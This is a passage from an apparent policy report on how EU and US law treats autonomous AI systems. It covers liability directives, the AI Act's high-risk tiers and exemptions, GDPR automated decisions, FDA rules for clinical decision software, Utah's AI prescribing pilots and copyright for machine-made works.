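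How much help a claimant received therefore depended on risk, but the proposal also drew a line based on autonomy. Its recitals excluded cases where an AI system only gave advice and a human acted on it, because the damage could be traced to the human in the usual way. This distinction resembles the one between the lower and higher steps of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If an agent asked for approval of some actions but not others, tenants would have had to find out which kind of action had frozen the pipes before they knew whether they could use the presumption.

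The proposal failed for political reasons. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal in October 2026, saying that national governments had shown "a big reluctance" and that no agreement was likely soon (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

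### What the Directive leaves out

Supporters of stronger consumer protection point first to financial harm. Pure economic loss, privacy breaches and discrimination don't by themselves give anyone a claim under the Directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and that the bank JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its agent causes. The typical mistakes of an agent that handles payments or bookings cause only financial loss, so the new liability may seldom apply to many agents.

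The exclusion exists because one faulty update to a payment system could cause small losses to millions of people and to everyone who was expecting money from them, and strict liability on that scale would be very hard to insure. The Directive leaves other claims intact, so customers can still sue for breach of contract. That is less useful when the provider wrote the contract in its own favour, although consumer law may limit how far it can go.

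The second gap concerns deployers, the businesses that use AI systems professionally. The Directive does not make them liable for carelessness unless they also count as manufacturers, for instance because they substantially modified the product. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Tech Policy Press that without the withdrawn directive victims still struggle to prove fault and causation, especially when AI systems make autonomous decisions. His colleague Alex Agius Saliba and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak called for new liability rules in the October debate.

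Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, Stanciuc reports. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said repeatedly that the Act is enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents. Benifei answers that a fine punishes a company without compensating anyone. He is right about compensation, and Síkela claimed only that the AI Act and the product liability rules cover "certain aspects" of liability. The better argument against a second directive is that national negligence law already applies to the letting company, whose ignored alerts would be fairly easy to prove. The gap is more serious where the deployer's mistake is hidden in how it configured the agent, because the Directive's disclosure rules apply only to claims about defective products.

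Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover testing and development. Under the Directive, a manufacturer has a defence if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer whose unreleased agent causes damage during a test could try to rely on this defence. A company whose computers the agent broke into would have no claim in any case, because the Directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons.

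## The EU AI Act's risk tiers and its exemption for minor tasks

The EU AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024, imposes duties before anyone suffers harm, whereas the Product Liability Directive makes the maker of Marta's heating agent liable only after the pipe has burst. The Act sorts AI systems into risk tiers. A system's tier depends mainly on the job its provider (the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name) intends it to do, and hardly at all on how independently it does that job.

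### Tiers that follow the use

The Act's definition of an AI system covers machines "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) repeat the Act's explanation that this means some degree of independence from human involvement. This threshold is low and determines only whether the Act applies. A chatbot that answers typed questions meets it as easily as an agent that works through the night.

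Above that threshold, the Act has four tiers. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, apps that create sexual images of real people without their consent. High-risk systems are legal but subject to heavy duties. A third group has only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Everything else has no specific obligations.

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III of the Act, a closed list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

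The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not cover an agent that picks and pays for a hotel while its user sleeps, but it does cover a program that only scores job applicants for a recruiter to consider and takes no action itself.

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. The deployer has to appoint competent people to oversee the system. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so providers have good reason to try to avoid the high-risk classification.

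### The way out in Article 6(3)

*Article 6* of the Act exempts a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, illustrate each condition.

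| Condition | Qualifies | Goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Spotting oddities in a teacher's grading | Inferring criteria from past grades and proposing a new one |
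| Preparatory task for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide that claim |

The exemption in Article 6(3) covers only the lowest steps of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale. A computer that narrows the options or recommends one already falls outside the exemption, several steps before it could act without approval. Article 6(3) draws a line where the machine starts to influence a human's judgment. This happens much earlier, and is much harder to see, than the point where the human may stop watching, which is the main line in vehicle law.

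A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets any of the four conditions for exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height need not count, because it involves no prediction or judgment. Software that checks whether an employer's interviewers are departing from past hiring patterns might meet the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics.

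The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. It has to document that assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to authorities on request. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept the registration duty but shortened the entry, which no longer has to include a summary of the provider's reasons. A rejected job applicant who looks up the software will be able to see which condition the provider relied on, but not why it thought the condition was met.

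Authorities can reclassify a system, and can fine a provider that misclassified one to avoid the rules. They have to notice it first.

### The Commission's narrow reading

The Commission argues that the exemption must be read narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

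The European Commission says a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk tier "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if oversight were enough to exempt them. The human's role matters only as evidence of what the system's own task is. If an official reads every application in full and the software only files them, the official's work helps to show that the software's task is procedural. If the software suggests an answer and the official signs it, the signature doesn't affect how the software is classified.

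The third condition mentions "proper human review". For the Commission, this means the reviewer must return to the material behind the original decision and consider it together with the software's finding. The Commission also requires the software to explain the discrepancy as well as flag it, and does not allow it to propose its own answer.

For preparatory tasks, the test is how close the output comes to the final decision. A system can qualify for the exemption if it gives the person deciding general information, but not if it evaluates the specific case. In hiring, the Commission says it is enough that a system "appreciably influences" the process, even if it never determines who gets the job.

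The test for high-risk status depends on what the provider intended, so it can catch tools with little real effect. A system that scores job applicants is still high-risk if the recruiter finds the scores useless and ignores them. Companies can fairly object to this, but a provider has to know its duties before the first sale, when nobody has used the system yet. The rule also helps providers, because the Commission doesn't ask for a separate assessment of risk. A system that meets one of the exemption's conditions and does no profiling is normally outside the high-risk tier even if some risk remains.

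The Act required the Commission to issue final guidelines by 2 February 2026, but even the draft came out after that date. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year. In early December the draft was apparently still the latest text. Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to start from the draft anyway, so a provider that disagrees with it will need to document its reasons.

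### Three agents and one shortlist

Suppose a software company sells a hiring product with three AI agents. An employer advertises a job and 400 people apply. The first agent collects the applications and files them in a database. The second writes a half-page summary of each. The third ranks the applicants and sends the top 20 to Nadia, a recruiter, who picks five to interview. In its brochure, the company describes each agent's work as preparatory and promises that a human makes every decision.

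| Agent | Judged alone | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Collector | Probably exempt | Organising CVs in a searchable database is one of the Commission's own examples of an exempt task |
| Summariser | Uncertain | Converting formats or classifying degrees is fine, but a competence profile that affects shortlisting is not |
| Ranker | High-risk | It scores and filters candidates, and it profiles them |

Any summary leaves things out, and a CV summariser that drops a volunteer post but keeps a two-year career break is weighing the candidate, however it is marketed. In a similar example about visa files, the Commission allows the exemption only if the software does not hide documents or suggest how credible they are. A summariser that copies fixed fields from each CV has a decent case for the exemption, but one that writes a paragraph on "key strengths" probably doesn't.

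The collector would lose its exemption if it also searched social media for people who matched the employer's criteria, because choosing whom to approach is part of recruitment.

None of this helps the software company much, because it sells the agents as a package. When several systems jointly influence a decision about a person, the European Commission treats them as a single system, and it expressly includes agents that work through linked actions. The collector and summariser therefore lose any exemption they would have had alone. Freshfields, a law firm, reads the remaining carve-out as limited to components that are genuinely separable and strictly procedural or preparatory. A fourth agent that booked the interviews after Nadia had chosen the candidates would probably qualify, since it would only arrange times.

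Nadia's freedom to override the ranking doesn't change the system's risk tier, and it protects applicants less than the brochure suggests. She can reject a weak candidate among the 20 she sees, but she can't select a strong one ranked 240th, because no human opens the other 380 files.

Suppose three companies each sell one agent, and Nadia's employer connects them. The collector's provider can truthfully say that its product only files documents. The European Commission notes that, under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. The employer might then have to document software it didn't build. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this. Employers will need them because connecting agents takes very little technical skill.

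### "Solely" automated decisions

EU data protection law had already tried to draw a line at human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent, but people can still demand human review under the contract and consent exceptions.

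The word "solely" makes this threshold on autonomy easy to avoid. For example, a bank that lets software refuse loans could pay somebody to click "confirm". Data protection authorities said early on that token involvement would not count, and that the human needs the authority and competence to change the result. That left a harder case, in which one company calculates a score and another company's employee makes the decision.

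The Court of Justice addressed this issue in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It gave her the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since it only supplied information to the businesses that did.

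The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. The Court reasoned that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it lacked the information.

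So a human step at the bank no longer defeats Article 22 automatically. Whether the article applies now depends on how often the human departs from the score, which a court can check. If a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, the score evidently determines most of the outcome. The figure isn't conclusive, because reviewers would also usually agree with an accurate score. It would help to know what happened when the score was wrong.

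The judgment also moved responsibility to the company that could explain the result. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

The 380 applicants whose applications nobody read have a strong case under Article 22 even without the SCHUFA ruling, since software alone rejected them. The ruling most helps the 20 who reached Nadia, if she nearly always interviews the top five. It is less clear who would be responsible to the applicants, but it would probably be the employer if the software company processes applications on the employer's instructions, whereas SCHUFA produced scores on its own account.

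Article 22 of the GDPR depends on how a decision was actually made and gives rights to the person affected, while Article 6(3) of the AI Act depends on what the provider intended and determines how the software has to be built. But the Commission's draft follows the Court's reasoning on the word "preparatory", so a company that relies on that word under one law should expect trouble under both.

### Do human overseers catch the mistakes?

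Autonomy matters again in the Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. *Article 14* requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". In Kolber's terms, this is a smooth standard inside a bumpy scheme, because the duty grows with a system's autonomy but applies only to systems already classed as high-risk. The Act gives no scale for measuring autonomy.

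The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, two people normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

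If the system is part of a product that injures someone, a missing stop function may also lead a court to presume a defect under the Product Liability Directive. American law on medical software similarly emphasizes whether a doctor can independently review the software's recommendation.

All of this assumes that a person who can intervene will do so when it matters. Recent experiments give reasons for doubt.

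In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI system that in some conditions favoured one racial group. With no AI or an unbiased one, participants chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured a group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The 90% comes from the most severe bias, and the participants were not professional recruiters, but their task was very close to Nadia's.

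Professionals also seem to follow discriminatory AI advice. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow both, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those who worked without AI showed less gender bias but still discriminated by nationality.

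Article 14 relies heavily on awareness, and a small medical trial tested something close to that. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who saw only correct advice. They didn't copy everything, since a doctor who did would have scored much lower, but their training didn't stop the bad advice from lowering their scores.

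Evidence from agents in everyday use is less direct. Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be a sensible way to supervise a competent agent, but the figures don't show how many mistakes either group missed.

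This evidence supports the Commission's refusal to let human review take a system out of the high-risk tier. It also casts doubt on Article 14, which depends on the same reviewers. A defender of the Act can answer that Article 14 regulates design, so a provider that knows about automation bias should design against it. The software could make Nadia record her own view of a candidate before showing the ranking, or mix lower-ranked files into her 20. A provider could also insert known errors and measure how many of them reviewers catch, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. Article 14 does not specifically require such a test, and without one it is hard to tell whether oversight is "effective".

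Reviewers also face a risk, because a deployer that appoints an overseer can blame that person if something goes wrong. Elish's moral crumple zone could easily form here too.

### Later dates

Most of these rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers separated the regulation from a wider package and sped up its passage so that it would take effect before the original deadline. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline.

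| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Delayed technical standards were one reason. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties.

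The delay is longer for some products than the table suggests. If a provider sells the first unit of a hiring system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same system after that date without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Nadia's supplier therefore has a reason to launch in November 2027 instead of January 2028. If replacing an agent's underlying model counts as a significant design change, most agents will lose this benefit within months.

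GDPR Article 22 already applies to all of them. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR in the same wider package, but these were still under negotiation when White & Case wrote.

### General-purpose agents

Sorting by intended use works well for a product with one purpose. Critics object that it fits general-purpose agents badly, because users can give them a new task at any moment. An assistant might draft a job advertisement, which could be a minor task, and minutes later rank the applicants, which is certainly not. The provider has to classify the assistant once, before it does either task.

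Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, which makes it high-risk. This is especially so where the uses are feasible and foreseeable. A line in the terms of service forbidding hiring decisions is not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote that use. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across instructions, contracts and sales material.

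Advertising counts towards a system's classification under the Act, which deals with the crudest way of gaming the tiers. A company couldn't advertise an agent that "handles your recruitment" and rely on small print to say that it doesn't. California similarly used Tesla's advertising against it, but there the advertising affected a sales licence, not the car's legal classification.

The reply is less useful as guidance for providers. A company that sells a general assistant could accept the high-risk label, but it would then have to manage the risks of uses ranging from credit scoring to asylum claims. Most companies will probably comply through careful drafting instead, consistently excluding those uses at little cost. The agent will still be able to rank CVs, and Nadia can still paste them in. Her employer may then have taken on the provider's duties under Article 25 by changing the system's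 purpose, perhaps without realising it, even though it can't document or alter the model and the original provider can.

Because the Act's tiers largely ignore autonomy, an agent that recommends one job candidate and then rejects another by itself stays in the same tier. Its tier can change when its use changes, though, and the Act has no equivalent of a car's log to show when that happened. High-risk systems must keep logs, but agents outside that tier don't have to, so the record may be missing when someone needs to show that an agent moved into a listed high-risk use.

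The 2026 regulation doesn't resolve this. It mentions "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies in a new annex of codes that outside assessors use to describe their expertise, but hiring software doesn't need an outside assessor.

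## US medical software that advises or replaces a doctor

Under the EU AI Act, software that recommends how to decide a benefits claim can't use the exemption for minor tasks, even if an official makes the decision. US law is more lenient towards software that advises doctors. If the doctor can check the reasons behind the advice, the software may need no regulatory approval.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software intended to diagnose or treat disease. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One is clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals decide how to care for a patient.

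### The four conditions

Decision support software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four conditions in the statute, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
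3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it when deciding about an individual patient.

Even the conditions about data involve differences of degree. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two and tries to draw the line with examples.

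The fourth condition depends on what the developer discloses. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the software's method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, along with a note of any missing patient information. For example, a program that ranks approved cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies is not a device if it provides the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. A similar program for depression treatments that does neither is a device.

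### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published draft guidance on clinical decision support software in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022, according to *Unpacking FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (Ackerman, Danzis and Kuhn, 2022). Under the final version, software that gave one specific answer was a device, because the FDA read "recommendations" as options for a doctor to choose between. Critics, including a senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions that were not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

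The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January with a minor correction. It did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Another law firm, Cooley, described the updates as incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

Software that gives a single specific answer still fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules. The statute hasn't changed, so future FDA leaders could withdraw this policy without Congress.

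| The FDA does not intend to enforce | The FDA still oversees |
|---|---|
| Recommending one antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Predicting the risk of future heart attacks and strokes | Predicting the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Choosing a care pathway for chronic back pain | Choosing one for acute back pain after an injury |
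| Drafting a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analysing the image to produce the findings |

The old reading gave developers a reason to pad a program's one clear answer with weak alternatives so they could present a list. The new policy removes that incentive, but the developer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate. A doctor who sees one answer also has nothing to compare it with.

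### A drug alert and a sepsis alarm

Suppose Grace, a family doctor, prescribes an antibiotic to a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin. Her prescribing software warns her that the combination can cause bleeding and links to the official drug labelling. The software is meant for professionals and uses a list of medicines, not an image or signal. Grace has time to read the labelling and choose another antibiotic. The FDA lists this kind of alert as an example of software that is not a device, provided the professional can review the basis for the alert.

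If the software sent the same warning to the patient, it would be a device, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. It would also fail the third condition if it cancelled the prescription by itself, because it would be replacing Grace's judgment.

A hospital program that combines a patient's laboratory results, temperature and notes to sound an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device. It gives a specific diagnosis, and it supports a decision so urgent that the nurse is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. It would still be a device if the screen explained those reasons in full. If the program also analysed hourly pulse readings, it would fail the first condition too, because those readings form a pattern.

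The FDA bases its reasoning on automation bias, which it expects to be worse under time pressure. A nurse may act on a false alarm or overlook a patient because no alarm has sounded. The less time a human has to intervene, the more the FDA demands of the manufacturer. American vehicle law does almost the reverse with level 2 cars, since the driver may have only a second to correct the steering but is still responsible for it.

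### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that detects the disease without a specialist reading the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore.

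Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas and upload the images. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, it recommends that the patient see an eye care professional; otherwise, it recommends returning in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). Because the software analyses a medical image, it would be a device even if a specialist checked every result.

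The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The researchers took as the correct answer the verdict of specialist graders, who assessed a more detailed set of images of the same eyes. Before the trial, the researchers set targets of more than 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without it whom the software clears).

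The published results were a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and the software could produce a result for 96.1% of patients. The FDA's figures were 87.4% and 89.5%, according to CLP's *FDA Clears AI-Based Device to Detect Diabetes-Related Eye Problems*. The trial included only 198 people with the disease, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 82% to 91%.

About 24% of the participants had more than mild retinopathy. Among 1,000 people with the same proportion, 238 would have the disease, and the software would detect about 208 of them and miss 30. It would also refer about 71 people who didn't have it, so roughly one referral in four would be unnecessary. Whether 30 missed cases is acceptable depends on the alternative. It may be too many if those 1,000 people would otherwise see an eye specialist every year, but if most would have no eye examination, the software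 would find many cases that would otherwise go undetected.

Later products compete on accuracy and convenience. AEYE Health's autonomous system works with a handheld camera, and the company reports sensitivity of 92% to 93% and specificity of 89% to 94%, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*.

### Who answers for the diagnosis

The maker of IDx-DR accepted liability for the software's diagnoses and took out malpractice insurance, the opposite of Tesla's position in Miami. Accepting liability made commercial sense because a family doctor who can't read a retinal image has little reason to buy a tool that makes them responsible for reading it correctly.

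The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' association, takes a similar view. Its coding system for medical services sorts AI into three classes by the work the machine does:

- *Assistive* software detects relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions.
- *Augmentative* software analyses or measures data and produces a clinically meaningful result, which a doctor then interprets.
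- *Autonomous* software interprets the data and reaches its own conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time.

The AMA divides the autonomous class into three levels. At level I the software offers options, and a doctor must act to carry one out. At level II it starts the process and gives the doctor a chance to override it. At level III it begins managing the patient's care, and the doctor must take the initiative to contest it. The division resembles Sheridan and Verplank's distinction between a computer that waits for approval and one that acts unless somebody objects.

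In a 2019 policy, the AMA argued that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for system failures and wrong diagnoses, and must accept it. This position benefits doctors, but it also places liability on the party better able to prevent the harm, since the developer can improve the software and the family doctor can only decide whether to use it.

The clinic still has duties, and it is at fault if the software detects a patient's retinopathy and the clinic loses the referral. If the software misses the disease, the patient's claim should be against the maker. Fault is harder to assign when a clinic uses the system on someone whom a doctor has already diagnosed with retinopathy, because the FDA cleared it only for people without that diagnosis.

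The AMA's classes describe a product's function and don't bind a court. A developer that wants to avoid liability could call its product augmentative and require a doctor to sign each result, much as a carmaker can keep a feature at level 2.

### Approving changes in advance

IDx-DR has changed since the FDA authorised it in 2018. The agency cleared an update in June 2022, after the maker tested the new version on data from 850 participants in the original trial, according to Innolitics (2022). Sensitivity was 87.7% and specificity 90.1%. Clearing each update separately works for occasional changes but is slow for software that its developer retrains every few months.

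In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA express power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

Suppose the maker of an eye-screening system plans to support a second camera. It promises to photograph 500 patients with both cameras, and to release the update only if sensitivity stays above 85% and specificity above 82.5%. If the update meets both thresholds, the maker can release it without applying again. Detecting glaucoma as well would be a new use outside the plan, so the maker would have to submit a new application.

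Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer might protect itself by writing a very broad risk assessment. A change control plan is harder to abuse because the FDA has to agree to its scope before the product changes. These plans suit products with one task and a measurable error rate much better than they suit a general-purpose assistant, because replacing the assistant's underlying model can change thousands of behaviours that no plan listed.

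The plans also apply only to devices. Developers can update exempt decision support software at any time, and an update that adds image analysis or removes the explanation can turn the software into a device without anyone outside the company noticing.

### Software that renews and writes prescriptions

Utah is testing software that takes over part of the decision to prescribe. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months if the relevant regulator agrees, and can extend the period twice. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not change doses, issue new prescriptions or handle controlled substances.

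At first a doctor approves every renewal. Once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in a group of medicines, the company can ask permission for the software to send renewals in that group straight to pharmacists, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The original agreement required only 250 prescriptions across all medicines.

Even 250 renewals is a small sample for detecting rare errors. If doctors find no dangerous mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 12 in 1,000, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

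According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a doctor was still approving every request about three months into the pilot, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that after five months, reviewing clinicians had agreed with the software in most cases. The first term was due to end in October 2026, and the office would have to make a new decision to extend it.

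Doctors' organisations objected. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the agreement late, set out its concerns in a letter on 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office.

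Utah then went further, approving three new pilots that could eventually provide care without human review, as Vaidya (2026) reported that October in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. One of them, run by Nolla Health, allows software to issue a patient's first prescription for an acne cream, choosing from preapproved treatments using photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews the decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The state instead describes two doctors approving each prescription at first and weekly reviews in the second stage.

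A state can't waive federal law. Nolla's software looks like a device under the FDA's reading of the statute, because it analyses images for a medical purpose and, once it prescribes by itself, no professional reviews its advice first. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began. The agency had already signalled that it did not plan to intervene in prescription renewals, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In practice, software that prescribes may reach patients under a state agreement, even though the maker of an eye test had to run a 900-patient trial.

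Utah assigns responsibility the same way at every stage. Each prescription carries the name and licence of a doctor, even if that doctor never saw it. The company must have malpractice cover that includes AI or insure itself, and its terms may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Patients therefore don't have to prove whether software or a person made the decision. But the named doctor could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the software's mistakes, unless the company's insurance or self-insurance protects them in practice.

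### Does anyone check the reasons?

Critics of the federal exemption object that doctors often won't review the basis for a recommendation even when they can. Doctors already dismiss many routine drug alerts, and in a trial in Pakistan, even doctors with training in AI did worse when a chatbot gave them wrong advice.

The fourth condition for the exemption is that the developer intended the software to let doctors independently review its recommendations. The software remains exempt even if a doctor clicks through every recommendation without reading it. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing, but the exemption doesn't require proof that doctors catch mistakes.

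The justification for the exemption depends on doctors properly reviewing the software's recommendations, because nobody else has to check the software before it reaches patients. Suppose a program makes 10,000 recommendations and 2% are wrong. If doctors properly review half of the recommendations and catch 80% of the errors in that half, they stop 80 of the 200 mistakes and 120 reach patients.

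Defenders can answer that textbooks also contain errors and don't need FDA approval. Requiring approval for every drug alert would delay tools that prevent harm, and doctors who carelessly follow bad advice can still be liable. This argument is persuasive for Grace's interaction alert, which states a fact she can look up in a minute. It is much weaker for a language model that recommends one treatment and writes a fluent explanation, because the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer and may make her less inclined to look further.

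Planted errors, like those used to test airport baggage screeners, would show how many doctors really check the software's choices. Utah instead measures how often doctors agree with the software. A pilot such as Nolla's must show at least 95% agreement to leave the first stage, and Nolla reports more than 96%. If doctors see the software's choice before making their own, automation bias will raise that figure, and the least attentive reviewers will agree most often.

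## How much of a work must be human under US copyright

Under US copyright law, someone who approves a picture that software has made doesn't become its author, although a doctor who signs a prescription that software has chosen does take responsibility for it. Copyright is the exclusive right to copy, sell and adapt a work such as a picture, a book or a program. It normally belongs to the author from the moment of creation, without any application. But an American author who wants to sue someone for copying their work usually has to apply to the U.S. Copyright Office for registration first, and the Office has to decide whether a human made what the applicant is claiming.

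### A picture with no human author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system he called the Creativity Machine. In 2019 he applied to register a picture it had generated, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner, and wrote on the form that the work was "Created autonomously by machine." The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal.

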